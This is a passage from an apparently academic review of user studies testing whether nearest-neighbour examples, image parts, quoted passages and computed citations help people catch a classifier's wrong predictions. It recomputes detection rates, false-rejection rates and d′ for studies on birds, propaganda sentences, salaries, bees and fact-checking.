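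With the feature-guided examples, people rated wrong readings as less correct (2.49 against 2.83 on the five-point scale, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations). They also judged more of the readings correctly overall (70% against 65%) and spent less time on each (about 13 seconds instead of 16).

The two groups rated right readings almost the same, at 4.33 and 4.35, so the typical examples don't seem to have made people more suspicious of them. The gain therefore looks like better discrimination and not just greater suspicion, although the two rates $H$ and $F$ would have been more informative than the 70% and 65%, which pool right and wrong readings.

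The gain amounts to about two more correct judgements in 36. Each group saw a different kind of example, and no group went without, so we can't tell whether people would have done better with no examples. Ratings of helpfulness, trust and satisfaction didn't differ between the groups, even though one group made more correct judgements.

### Sentences that may be propaganda

Written examples pose a different difficulty because they take time to read. In *PROTOTEX*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) built a classifier that detects propaganda in sentences from news articles. It learns 20 prototypes, which are reference points that represent groups of similar training sentences, and classifies a new sentence by its distances to them. To explain a decision, it shows the training sentence closest to each of the five prototypes that most influenced the decision.

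These examples are more closely tied to the decision than ordinary neighbours are, because the distances to the prototypes determine the answer. An ordinary search finds similar cases only after the network has decided. The explanation is therefore faithful, meaning it reflects how the program reached its answer, but it does not necessarily help people notice when the answer is wrong.

The user study had 20 test sentences, and the classifier was wrong on half of them. Das and colleagues collected 540 responses from crowd workers and warned them that the model was wrong half the time. People who saw only the sentence answered correctly in 59% of cases. For people who saw the prediction and the five examples, the result depended heavily on whether the model was right. They answered correctly in 84% of cases when it was always right and 26% when it was always wrong. (Nobody used four different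 models. Das and colleagues simulated accuracy levels of 0%, 50%, 75% and 100% by selecting from the responses afterwards.)

Since there were only two possible answers, this means people rejected 26% of the wrong predictions and at most 16% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.35. They had been told to expect errors in half of the cases but still followed most of the wrong predictions.

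The two figures also show how good the model has to be before this display is worth having. If the model is right in a share $p$ of cases, people's accuracy is about

$$A(p)=0.84\,p+0.26\,(1-p)=0.26+0.58\,p.$$

$A(p)$ exceeds the unaided 59% when $p$ is above roughly 57%. But someone who accepted every prediction would score $p$, which is higher than $A(p)$ when $p$ is above roughly 62%. People with the display therefore do better than both unaided people and the model only when $p$ is between roughly 57% and 62%. When $p$ is 75%, the formula gives about 70%, close to the 67% that Das and colleagues report, while accepting every prediction would give 75%.

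It is harder to say how much of this the examples caused, because no group saw the prediction alone. One group saw the examples without the prediction, and that group's accuracy was 38% when the model was always wrong. So the examples may have pulled people towards the wrong answer even without the prediction. This is also uncertain, because the 59% covers all 20 sentences, and the ten that the model got wrong may be harder for people too.

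People who saw five randomly chosen training sentences, without a prediction, answered correctly in 44% of cases, 15 points below people who saw no examples, so irrelevant examples were evidently worse than none. When the classifier was right half the time, people did better with the examples it selected than with random ones, which means the selection contributed something. But they still did worse than people who saw no examples. If Das and colleagues had included only the random control, the classifier's examples would have looked helpful.

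### Salaries and professions

The most favourable result comes from a small study in which the examples revealed the model's mistakes. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, gave 26 participants one of two tasks. Half judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half read an online biography and chose the person's profession from five options. Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the model's prediction and an explanation, thinking aloud as they went. The model was wrong in 6 of the 16 cases.

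For half of the cases, people saw a feature-based explanation, which marked how strongly each detail or word had counted for or against the prediction. For the other half, they saw the two nearest neighbours from the training set, each with its true answer and the model's answer for it.

With examples, participants' accuracy rose from 61% to 71% on the salaries and from 60% to 71% on the professions, above the model's own 62.5% on these cases. With feature-based explanations, accuracy was 61% on the salaries and 64% on the professions. Chen and colleagues describe the statistics as exploratory, and the salary gain with examples is only marginally significant.

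They also published enough counts to calculate error detection. On the salary task, where rejecting a wrong prediction means giving the right answer, participants' unaided answers contradicted 18 of the 39 wrong predictions they were later shown with examples. After seeing the predictions and examples, they rejected 15. The number of right predictions they contradicted fell from 18 to 6 out of 65. Overall, d′ rose from about 0.5 to about 1.0. Unlike the melanoma doctors, whose d′ hardly changed, these participants got better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. But they also became more willing to accept predictions, and they caught slightly fewer errors than they would have by keeping their first answers.

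Chen and colleagues traced the benefit to displays in which the model had been wrong about both neighbours. Participants took this as a sign that the model could not handle the new case. The following table combines their two tasks. Each entry gives the number of cases that people got right alone and then with the examples.

| Model's answers for the two neighbours | Prediction wrong | Prediction right |
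|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 15 → 20 of 23 | no cases |
| One wrong | 10 → 5 of 22 | 22 → 27 of 37 |
| Both right | 13 → 9 of 33 | 66 → 87 of 93 |

In this sample, two failures among the neighbours appeared only with wrong predictions, and people heeded the warning. A single failure was useless as a warning because it appeared with 28% of the wrong predictions and 28% of the right ones. On the 55 wrong predictions without two failures, correct answers fell from 23 to 14. The feature-based explanations misled people in much the same way. With them, correct answers on wrong predictions fell from 31 to 16 out of 78.

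This warning depends on the model making mistakes on its own training cases, as the one in this study did. Large neural networks often fit their training data almost perfectly. The predictions such a model makes for nearly all the neighbours would then be correct, even if its prediction for the new case was wrong. A designer could avoid this problem by choosing neighbours from labelled cases that the model had not trained on.

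The examples probably worked better because participants thought aloud, which makes it hard to accept a prediction without considering it, and because most of them had graduate degrees and experience with machine learning. The five participants with the lowest unaided scores gained most, rising from 44% to 70% with examples. Some of that rise is expected when people selected for a poor score try again, but the same five reached only 52.5% with feature-based explanations. Of the 11 participants who said they preferred feature-based explanations, 7 had done better with examples.

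### Two studies with the opposite result

Chen and colleagues contrast their findings with an experiment that Wang and Yin published in 2021, in which feature-based explanations helped people accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones, but examples did not. Wang and Yin showed participants two examples from tabular data, one that the model had assigned to the same class as the query and one that it had assigned to a different class. The model had classified both examples correctly.

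That rule removes everything that worked in the other study, because the model can never appear to fail on a neighbour and the labels always split one to one. Chen and colleagues also suspect that examples chosen this way were often not very similar to the query, which would leave people with little to compare.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* offers better evidence about error detection, because it has 274 participants and a group that saw only the prediction. The participants, mostly students and crowd workers, identified the birds in 12 photographs using a reference picture for each species. They answered first alone and then again after seeing the model's suggestion, which was wrong for 5 of the 12 photographs. One group saw the suggestion without an explanation. The other groups also saw coloured highlighting of important regions, the two nearest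 neighbours from the training data, or those neighbours with highlighting added. The neighbours had no labels.

The next table compares RSR and RAIR for this experiment with those for Chen's. Chen's figures come from pooling the published cases of both tasks, while this experiment's are averages over people, so the direction of the differences matters more than their size.

| | RSR | RAIR |
|---|---|---|
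| Chen and colleagues, features | 42% | 71% |
| Chen and colleagues, examples | 63% | 62% |
| *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, prediction only | 89% | 41% |
| The same, features | 84% | 33% |
| The same, examples | 79% | 49% |
| The same, examples with highlighting | 73% | 50% |

In Chen's study, people shown examples instead of features were better at keeping a correct answer when the model's prediction was wrong, but somewhat worse at switching to the model's prediction when it was right. In the bird experiment, examples had the opposite effect on both abilities.

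The statistically reliable differences, in RAIR against highlighting and in RSR against the prediction alone, come from pooling the two groups that saw neighbours. Pooling matters a good deal for RSR, where the two groups together scored 12.8 points below the prediction-only group, but the group with plain examples scored 9.5 points below it. Even the pooled figure is very uncertain. The RAIR advantage over the prediction alone was about 8 points, which was not statistically reliable by itself.

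### Where the disagreement comes from

The control condition accounts for part of it. The bird examples added nothing to overall accuracy, and the model's suggestion itself produced the improvement. People who saw the examples improved by 7.3 points, from 58.1% to 65.4%, while the prediction-only group improved by 7.2 points, from 59.7% to 66.9%. The examples were still a success by Chen's standard, because people who saw them did better than they did alone and better than the model's 58.3%.

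Chen's study has no group that saw only the prediction, so some of its ten-point gain may likewise be due to the prediction rather than the examples. The comparison with feature-based explanations doesn't settle this. Those explanations came with the same predictions and produced a much smaller gain, or none, so the examples were clearly better. But the feature-based explanations may have made participants do worse than they would have with the prediction alone, in which case the examples could beat them without adding anything to the prediction.

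The selection rules explain more. In the bird experiment, both neighbours belonged to the species that the model had suggested in 10 of the 12 cases, including 4 of the 5 in which the suggestion was wrong. In those 4 cases, a participant who recognized the bird correctly saw the name of a different species, followed by two photographs of that species that looked very much like the bird. One would expect neighbours that match the model's wrong suggestion to persuade people. Chen's participants could see the true answers and the model's past failures, and the table of neighbours above suggests that they did badly whenever those failures were missing.

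A second part of the bird experiment supports this reading. Participants saw new photographs with only the explanation and had to guess which species the model would suggest. When the model was wrong and both neighbours belonged to its chosen species, people shown neighbours guessed its answer 34 percentage points more often than people shown highlighting. The examples helped people predict the model's answer, but didn't help them judge whether it was right.

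The task also matters, though less clearly. Most adults have some views about salaries and professions, and a biography can teach them something new. One of Chen's participants noticed that a profile mentioned the same sophisticated kind of art venue as two neighbouring examples, both of professors, and so correctly rejected the prediction "teacher". Two unlabelled photographs of similar birds give participants less to reason with, particularly if they already have a reference picture.

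*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* cites an image-classification study by Humer and colleagues in which examples helped people identify wrong advice, unlike in the bird experiment. Examples also did not work for tables in Wang and Yin's study or for text in the propaganda study, so the results do not support a general rule that examples work for text and tables but fail for pictures.

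The rule for selecting examples looks like the strongest of the three explanations, because people caught wrong predictions mainly when the examples looked different from those shown with correct predictions. No single experiment has varied the rule while holding the task and the prediction-only control constant, so this is an inference from studies that differ in several ways at once.

### Neighbours from several plausible classes

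If examples from the predicted class alone tend to persuade people that the prediction is right, one remedy is to show neighbours from each plausible class. *PCNN* (probable-class nearest neighbours) does this for photographs of birds, cars and dogs. In a study, people who saw these neighbours relied less on wrong predictions and decided more accurately than people who saw examples from the top class only.

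This is the result Fok and Weld expected from the maze argument. Accuracy also rose, so any increase in false rejections must have been smaller than the increase in errors caught. Again, both displays included examples, so the comparison doesn't show how either would do against the prediction alone. The display that did better might improve on showing no examples, or it might only undo some of the harm of top-class examples.

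Wang and Yin also showed participants an example from a competing class, but it didn't help them. The most likely reason for the different result is that people can compare photographs by eye, but can't tell from two rows of numbers in a table which differences matter.

A separate program also compared the query with each of the same neighbours, and combining its scores with the classifier's own made predictions more accurate on all three image collections. So the comparison contained information that the classifier's confidence lacked, which is more encouraging than what Jiang and colleagues found for plain distances in large image collections. A designer could also use the comparison to improve the prediction, so that fewer errors would reach the person.

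### Language models in place of participants

Experiments with people are slow, and most of the studies above omit a control group that would have been useful. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested whether language models could stand in for participants. They gave 14 models adapted versions of five published experiments, including both of Chen's tasks. Each model answered 16 cases in each of 26 rounds, under three conditions: no advice, advice with feature-based explanations, and advice with two nearest neighbours.

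Kenny and colleagues don't expect a model to reach the same accuracy as people. They ask only whether it ranks the conditions in the same order. If $\mu(i)$ is people's average score in condition $i$, and $\epsilon(i)$ is the amount by which the language model's average differs from it, the order of two conditions is certain to survive when

$$|\epsilon(i)-\epsilon(j)|<|\mu(i)-\mu(j)|.$$

A model that scores 20 points too high everywhere still gets the order right. Large differences between conditions are easier to reproduce than small ones.

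On the salary task, the order among Chen's participants was examples first, then no advice, then features. All 14 models produced an order that correlated positively with this one, and four reproduced it exactly. Some of this agreement could be chance, because three conditions have only six possible orders, and half of those correlate positively with any given one. For six of the 14 models, the uncertainty range for the correlation included negative values.

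The order of the two lowest conditions in the human results is uncertain, because people scored 61.1% with no advice and 60.6% with features, with standard errors of about 3 and 4 points. A model that reversed them would score lower for missing a difference that is probably noise. On the biographies, the models did so well without advice that explanations had little room to help, and Kenny and colleagues left that task out of their main analysis.

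The re-run also doesn't amount to a replication with a larger sample, because repeated answers from one language model show how much that model varies, as Kenny and colleagues acknowledge, and don't reproduce the differences between people. Kenny and colleagues recommend using the method alongside user studies, for instance to choose which displays are worth testing on people. It could help with that when two displays differ a lot. For error detection, it has the same gap as the original design, because it has no condition with the prediction alone and it scores accuracy over right and wrong predictions together.

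## Experiments with fragments: image parts and quoted passages

Viewers shown a whole photograph have to work out which part matters, and most lay people won't think to compare the colour under a warbler's tail. A designer can instead draw boxes around the matching patches or, with text, quote the passage that supports an answer. Several experiments have tested whether pointing to the relevant part helps people catch more errors, and those using bird photographs provide the most direct comparison.

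### How a program pairs patches

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) presents two four-step classifiers that compare photographs patch by patch.

1. An ordinary cosine search over whole images finds the 50 training photographs closest to the query.
2. The program divides the query and each of the 50 into a grid of 7 × 7 patches, and every patch gets its own feature vector.
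3. It pairs patches of the query with patches of the stored photograph and scores the stored photograph by its five best pairs.
4. It ranks the 50 photographs again by this score, and the commonest label among the top 20 becomes the prediction.

The classifiers differ in the third step. One of them, CHM-Corr, uses a separate network to find the counterpart of each query patch, such as the beak for a beak. It ignores patches that contribute little to the resemblance and adds up the five highest similarities:

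$$s(Q,G)=\sum_{(i,j)\in L}\cos(q_i,g_j).$$

$Q$ is the query, $G$ is the stored photograph, $q_i$ and $g_j$ are the vectors of two paired patches, and $L$ is the set of five pairs. The other classifier, EMD-Corr, uses the earth mover's distance, which measures the least effort needed to rearrange one set of patches into another. EMD-Corr keeps the five pairs that account for most of the rearrangement.

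The screen then shows up to five neighbours from the predicted class, with coloured boxes around the five pairs of patches. Nguyen and colleagues tried other numbers of pairs, but nine or more made the picture too crowded to interpret, and three gave people too little information. The scores of these pairs decide the ranking, so the boxes show what the program used, as the prototypes did in the propaganda classifier.

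But the program picks the five pairs because they look alike. A Tennessee Warbler and an Orange-crowned Warbler match well at the beak and the wing. If the network detects the colour under the tail, that patch will match badly and probably won't be among the five. The boxes may therefore draw attention away from the one place where the birds differ.

### What the boxes changed

The study had 709 lay participants, recruited online. Half judged bird photographs from a collection of 200 species. The rest judged photographs from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 classes of mostly familiar animals and objects. Each person saw 30 photographs, each with a label and a confidence score, and said whether the label was right. The samples contained equal numbers of right and wrong predictions.

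About 60 people used each of six displays. The control showed only the prediction of an ordinary neural network. Another display showed whole neighbours from a plain nearest-neighbour classifier. The other four showed the neighbours chosen by the two patch-based classifiers, with the boxes either visible or hidden. Comparing each classifier's displays with and without boxes is the best test of the effect of pointing to a part, because the classifier stays the same.

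Nguyen and colleagues report accuracy $A$ and the share of predictions people rejected, $R$, for every group. With half the predictions wrong, these determine the detection rate and the false-rejection rate:

$$H=A+R-0.5,\qquad F=R-A+0.5.$$

The calculation reproduces the separate rates that they give for the birds.

| Display | Birds: $H$ | Birds: $F$ | Birds: d′ | ImageNet: $H$ | ImageNet: $F$ | ImageNet: d′ |
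|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 41% | 10% | 1.05 | 71% | 8% | 1.96 |
| Whole neighbours | 33% | 4% | 1.35 | 56% | 5% | 1.84 |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 39% | 7% | 1.17 | 59% | 4% | 2.03 |
| CHM-Corr, boxes visible | 53% | 14% | 1.17 | 60% | 5% | 1.87 |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 35% | 7% | 1.09 | 60% | 5% | 1.93 |
| EMD-Corr, boxes visible | 50% | 15% | 1.04 | 64% | 6% | 1.89 |

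The boxes raised detection on the birds by about 15 percentage points with either classifier. Overall accuracy also rose by about 4 points, a statistically significant improvement. But false rejections doubled and d′ did not increase, so people had only become more willing to reject.

That greater willingness to reject predictions would have lowered accuracy at the natural error rate. CHM-Corr misidentifies about 167 in every 1,000 bird photographs. At the rates in the table, people with the boxes would catch 89 of these errors instead of 65, but they would also reject 117 correct predictions instead of 61. Their accuracy would fall from about 84% to 81%, below the 83% they would get by accepting everything. The boxes would still be worthwhile if a missed error does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a needless rejection.

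Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people may have doubted the predictions more because some boxes sat on background or uninformative patches. That fits a change in threshold, because a box around sky gives people a reason to distrust the classifier but little information about which bird is in the picture, and correct predictions can have such boxes too.

They also conclude that whole neighbours "fool" people, since the group that saw them caught only 33% of the wrong bird predictions, against 41% in the control group. But the same group made far fewer false rejections and had the highest d′. It is safer to treat the bird displays as roughly equal in d′, because the differences are small and each classifier had its own photographs and its own mistakes.

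All participants, including the control group, saw six representative pictures of the predicted species before each bird photograph, so the experiment measures the effect of adding close neighbours to typical examples.

On ImageNet, the boxes made no statistically significant difference to accuracy, and people did best with the prediction alone. They rejected 71% of the wrong predictions when they saw only the prediction, and 56% to 64% in the other conditions. For example, two of the classifiers labelled a photograph of a tow truck "cab". Everyone who saw only the label rejected it, while three of the six people who also saw neighbours accepted it. Most adults know what a tow truck looks like, so the neighbours could add little except apparent support for the wrong answer.

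### Prototype parts

Related classifiers learn their fragments during training. ProtoPNet picks out prototype parts, which are patches of training images meant to capture what is typical of a class. It classifies a new bird image by how strongly the image's regions resemble these patches, and the explanation pairs each region with the prototype it resembles. ProtoTree arranges such parts in a decision tree, where each branch depends on whether a part is present.

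Kim, Meister and colleagues tested both in *HIVE* (2021), along with two methods that highlight regions of the query image. Their studies had nearly 1,000 participants. For the prototype methods, people graded how similar the paired parts looked. People also judged a prediction from its explanation (the agreement task) and tried to pick the correct class from the explanations for several classes (the distinction task).

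The explanations led people to trust predictions even when the predictions were wrong, and the explanations for right and wrong predictions were too similar for people to tell the two apart. Prototype parts therefore failed to meet the condition for error detection that the theory started from. A wrong prediction also comes with a list of matching parts, because some region of the image always resembles a prototype best.

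*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for using graded similarity ratings, since people differ widely when they put a number on something so vague. It also objects that participants never saw the activation values, which measure how strongly each part matched. The second objection matters more for error detection, because hiding these values removes a useful warning if wrong predictions tend to rest on weak matches. Showing them would make the test fairer to the classifiers, but people would then be reading a confidence score, and any improvement might come entirely from that score rather than from the pictures.

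### What birders prefer

People who use bird identification software like the idea of explanations based on image parts. For *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Seven had been birding for more than a few years or did bird-related work, and another seven were beginners. Each participant saw mock-ups of four kinds of explanation: a heatmap over the photograph, similar example photographs, named concepts, and prototype parts.

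Participants preferred the two part-based kinds of explanation, concepts and prototypes, which they found closest to how people reason and explain. This is plausible, since birders identify birds by their parts. Participants also expected explanations to help them decide when to trust the app, improve their own skills and take photographs that the app could identify more easily.

The birders' preference for parts doesn't show that parts would help them catch the app's mistakes. The interviewers had no access to Merlin's model and drew the explanations themselves, so the mock-ups could not have the flaws of a real system's explanations. In *HIVE*, people who saw the output of working prototype classifiers could not do what these birders hoped to do. The preference is still useful to a designer, because people are more likely to look at an explanation they like.

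### Generated pictures of bees

In *CoProNN*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) made a stronger claim for image parts, using photographs of five easily confused species of wild bee. An entomologist proposed three visual concepts that together distinguish the species: fuzzy orange, fuzzy yellow with black stripes, and smooth shiny dark brown. An image generator produced pictures of each concept. For a new photograph, the program finds the nearest of these pictures in the classifier's feature space and shows the concepts that appear often enough among them.

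The explanation names a structural feature and illustrates it with an artificial picture. One advantage over boxes is that an expert chose the features because they distinguish the species. Someone who reads "fuzzy orange" under a photograph of a shiny brown bee has a specific reason to reject the prediction.

In the user study, a control group of 41 people saw only the predictions, and 34 others also saw the explanations. Each person judged ten photographs, two of which had wrong predictions. The control group agreed with 29.3% of the wrong predictions, and the group that saw explanations agreed with 23.5%. Chiaburu and colleagues write that this "demonstrates" that the explanations help people identify wrong predictions.

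The percentages correspond to 24 of 82 judgements and 16 of 68, a difference of 5.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about −8 to +20, so the result doesn't demonstrate that the explanations helped, and they could have made people noticeably worse. The difference in overall accuracy, 82.4% with explanations and 80.5% without, is just as hard to distinguish from chance.

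An experimenter can make up for having only two wrong items per person by recruiting more people. This study would have needed roughly 460 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of this size. But more people would not solve a more serious problem, which is that all the wrong predictions came from the same four photographs. Results from four photographs can't show how the method performs on a classifier's errors in general.

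Chiaburu and colleagues picked four errors where the displayed concepts matched the wrongly predicted species, so the explanations supported the mistakes. This choice counts in the study's favour, because one would expect such explanations to increase overreliance, and there is no sign that they did. The result is a good reason to run a larger experiment.

### Passages that people can open

A passage of text can give the answer outright, which a patch of plumage usually can't. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 crowd workers check eight claims from fact-checking websites. A language model labelled each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Two evidence documents were one click away on the same screen. One group saw nothing more, a second saw a written explanation of the verdict, and a third an explanation of the model's uncertainty.

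In pilots, Warren and colleagues asked participants whether each claim was true, but participants read the evidence and paid little attention to the model. The final version therefore asked whether to use the model's verdict or do more research, with a limit of five minutes per claim.

People used the verdict in 73.4% of cases when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. Counting "do more research" as a rejection gives a detection rate of 64%, a false-rejection rate of 27% and a d′ of about 1.0. This may overstate detection, because someone may want more research without suspecting an error. The type of explanation made no detectable difference.

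Every group could open the evidence, so the experiment cannot isolate its effect, but the results give some indirect support to the idea that it helped. Warren and colleagues balanced the model's certainty across right and wrong verdicts, so certainty could not help anyone detect an error. Yet even the group without explanations used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones. Those people must have relied on the documents, their own knowledge or how plausible the claim sounded. They named the evidence as a basis for 68% of their decisions and their own knowledge for 26%.

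People also used the documents far more than in earlier studies, where they followed links to outside sources in at most 28% of cases. In this study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. The share was 83% in the group without explanations and only 55% to 57% in the groups with them. When an explanation already quotes the evidence, some readers seem to decide that they don't need to open the documents.

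### Citations for computed numbers

When a chatbot analyses data, the evidence for its claims is a calculation. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built citations that show this calculation. A user who points at a percentage sees the steps behind it, such as which visitors to an online shop the program selected and how many of them reached the checkout.

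Two experiments each had 90 participants whose work involved data analysis. Participants rated ten claims from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate) and saw no explanation, the program code with its output, or a citation. All the claims in the first experiment were correct, and both kinds of explanation raised the ratings, which could reflect better judgement or greater willingness to believe. In the second experiment, four of the ten claims were wrong.

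| Display | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1.11 | 1.63 | −0.52 |
| Code and output | 2.40 | 0.03 | 2.37 |
| Citation | 2.79 | −2.17 | 4.96 |

It is unclear how much of the large effect reported for citations came from the citations themselves. The citation group also saw every wrong claim marked in red, with the conflicting value in red beside it, and no group saw citations without these marks. The experimenters supplied the marks, which were never wrong, whereas a real checking program would miss some errors and flag some correct claims.

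The code is a better test of evidence because nobody had marked the errors in it. People who saw it rated correct claims well above wrong ones, although more than half of them were beginners at programming or had no experience of it. People who saw no explanation rated the wrong claims slightly higher than the correct ones. One wrong claim was that the shop had over 2,000 times as many sessions from the United States as from Colombia, when the calculated ratio was 1,844. Anyone who finds the 1,844 in the output can see the mistake. Comparing two numbers takes much less work than repeating the analysis, and Fok and Weld expect a useful explanation to make checking easier in this way. Law and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the participants rated claims and didn't have to act on them.

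### How an accurate quotation misleads

A quotation can be accurate word for word and still support a false conclusion. One claim in the fact-checking study was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. The claim comes from a widely shared image that misrepresents a longer passage. The original says that a badly placed windmill may never generate that much energy, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. Someone who sees only the part about bad sites can't tell that the rest is missing.

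The language model in that study similarly took words out of context. One document's heading denied that a professor had made the claim. The explanation of the model's uncertainty quoted the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" from that heading and listed them as agreeing with the claim. A reader who opened the document would have found the "didn't" a few words earlier.

A program that looks only for passages supporting its answer has the same weakness as a search within the predicted class. Suppose 10% of its answers are wrong, and it finds a convincing passage for 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Finding such a passage then lowers the chance of error only from 10% to about 8.6%, much less than most readers would assume.

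Numbers can lose their context too. Another wrong claim in the citation experiments was that email brought in 45% of traffic from visitors aged 45 to 70. The 45% was correct for visitors of all ages, but the analysis had left out the step that selected the age group. A chemist has the same problem when a molecule shares a fragment with a known mutagen but differs in the rest of its structure.

Opening the full document protects against quotes taken out of context only if the document is short enough to read and contains the missing context. Warren and colleagues found their participants fairly alert to evidence used out of context, but doubt this would hold for longer or more complex documents. The participants also had no information about where the documents came from, and some took statistics as a sign of a reliable source. A program that selects passages for persuasiveness could easily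 exploit that habit.

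## Experiments with domain experts who face wrong predictions

Unlike most lay participants in the bird and Kannada experiments, experts can often name the right class themselves and compare a wrong prediction with their own answer. But they may trust three convincing photographs as readily as lay people do. Only a few experiments have shown experts past cases alongside predictions that were sometimes wrong.

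### Birders and three unnamed photographs

The fullest of these experiments is the bird study by Morrison and colleagues. Its 136 participants came from birding and conservation groups and an online panel. They first took a test with six photographs, three of familiar birds such as a Herring Gull and three of birds that are hard to identify, including a female Hooded Warbler, which looks quite unlike the male. A clustering algorithm then split them by score into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. "Expert" here therefore means someone who did well on six photographs, and only 45 of the 136 participants worked mainly in biology, conservation or the environment.

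Each participant judged twelve birds in two stages, first alone and then with the model's prediction and an explanation. They had to open the explanation before continuing. For 42 of the experts and 25 of the non-experts, the explanation was the three nearest photographs from the whole training set. The others read a short generated description of the bird's belly, breast and head.

Six of the twelve predictions were wrong. Among both the right and the wrong predictions, half came with matching examples, where all three photographs showed the predicted species. The other half came with mismatching examples, where at least two of the three showed some other species. (The paper calls these explanations "correct" and "incorrect". The terms are confusing, because a "correct" explanation of a wrong prediction consists of three photographs of the wrong bird.)

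The screen didn't name the species in the three photographs, so participants had to identify the birds themselves to notice a mismatch with the prediction. If the prediction was "Orange-crowned Warbler" and the photographs showed Tennessee Warblers, an expert could recognize the difference, but a beginner could not. At least one participant noticed that some of the photographs showed the wrong species.

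The next table gives the effect of showing matching examples instead of mismatching ones.

| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| RSR (model wrong, person first right) | 29% instead of 57% | no reliable difference |
| RAIR (model right, person first wrong) | 16 points higher (p = 0.10) | 26 points higher (p = 0.01) |
| Deception measure, examples | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Deception measure, written descriptions | 0.11 | 0.06 |

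Experts who had identified the bird correctly kept their answer in 57% of cases when the examples did not match the model's wrong prediction, and in only 29% when they did. Matching examples therefore misled experts more. (One sentence in the paper's results says the reverse, but it contradicts both these averages and the regression coefficient of −1.40 that it interprets.)

The 29% is very low. These people could name the bird, but in about seven cases out of ten they gave up the right answer after seeing the wrong name and three photographs supporting it.

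The deception measure, which Morrison and colleagues introduce, combines the two reliance measures into one distance:

$$\text{DoR}=\sqrt{(\text{RAIR}_C-\text{RAIR}_I)^2+(\text{RSR}_C-\text{RSR}_I)^2}.$$

$C$ stands for matching examples and $I$ for mismatching ones. For experts, the measure is $\sqrt{0.16^2+0.28^2}\approx 0.32$. Squaring the differences removes their signs, so the measure would also be 0.32 if matching examples had made experts better at both keeping right answers and accepting right advice. The two differences, taken separately, show that matching examples moved experts towards the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. This is mostly an increase in willingness to accept predictions, whereas the coloured boxes made lay people less willing to accept them.

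Some displays in the experiment used words such as "definitely", and others used "might be". The wording had no detectable effect on either kind of reliance, which also suggests that people were guided by the photographs rather than by how confident the text sounded. Some participants more or less said so when asked about wording. One wanted assertive language when "all of the reference pictures match up" and no similar species exists.

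### How far the photographs were responsible

The experiment paired half of the right predictions and half of the wrong ones with mismatching examples, so a mismatch contained no information about whether a prediction was right. A birder who treated a mismatch as a warning would do better on the wrong predictions and worse on the right ones, which is roughly what happened with the experts. The study measures how strongly people respond to the warning, but how much they would benefit from it in ordinary use depends on how often examples mismatch there.

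The invented rates from the discussion of theory give some idea. There, most neighbours disagreed with 60% of wrong predictions and 10% of right ones. If a program searched only the predicted species, its examples would always match, and experts would keep 29% of their right answers against a wrong prediction. With a search over all species, they would keep about

$$0.6\times 57\%+0.4\times 29\%\approx 46\%.$$

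RAIR would drop by 16 points in a tenth of the cases with right predictions, a small loss of 1.6 points overall. On these assumptions, the choice of search would make a large difference to experts, nearly all of it beneficial.

That calculation assumes that the photographs caused the difference between 57% and 29%, which the design does not establish. Morrison and colleagues sorted existing photographs by what the search returned and found ten for each combination, rather than showing the same bird with matching examples to some people and mismatching examples to others. If the model misidentifies a bird and the bird's three nearest neighbours all belong to the wrong species, the bird probably does look like that species. Experts might give up their answer more easily for such a bird even if they saw only the wrong name.

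Counting only cases where the expert was right at first removes part of this problem, because it excludes birds the expert couldn't identify, but it doesn't remove differences in how sure the experts were. The study had no prediction-only control using the same photographs, which would have resolved the problem. Without that control, we also can't tell whether the mismatching examples helped experts resist a wrong prediction or merely did less harm than the matching ones.

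Mismatching examples also came in two kinds. Morrison and colleagues report that the three photographs showed a mixture of species in 90% of the mismatching displays for right predictions, but in only 40% of those for wrong predictions. In the other 60%, all three must have shown a single species other than the predicted one. In their Tennessee Warbler example, that species was the true one, so an expert who had already written "Tennessee Warbler" saw three pictures supporting that answer. Such a display would plausibly help, but a confusing mixture of birds might work quite differently, and the published averages combine both kinds.

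These averages come from fairly few judgements. The 42 experts judged wrong predictions 126 times with matching examples and 126 times with mismatching ones. They identified 46% of all the birds correctly on their own. If that rate applied to these birds too, each RSR figure would rest on about 58 judgements, and the 28-point difference would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 45 points. Even that interval is too narrow, because the same few photographs and people recur throughout.

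The RSR comparison is barely informative for non-experts, because they had so few right answers to lose. Without help they identified only 25 of 300 birds. At that rate, people gave a right answer and then saw a wrong prediction in only about six judgements per condition. The lack of a reliable difference therefore doesn't mean that matching examples left non-experts unaffected.

With matching examples, non-experts got 49.3% of the birds right in their final answers, almost exactly the 50% they would have scored by accepting every prediction. With mismatching examples, they got 36.7% right. Since they could rarely name a bird without help, most of that loss must come from rejecting correct predictions, apparently because even beginners could see that the photographs looked wrong.

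Experts scored 55.4% with the model and its examples, compared with 45.8% for experts alone and 50% for the model alone. Morrison and colleagues call this complementary performance, meaning that person and model together do better than either alone. However, the tests they report compare experts with non-experts, not assisted experts with the model. The model's 50% also results from how they selected the images. It was right on 86% of the images they chose from, and an expert would have far more trouble improving on that.

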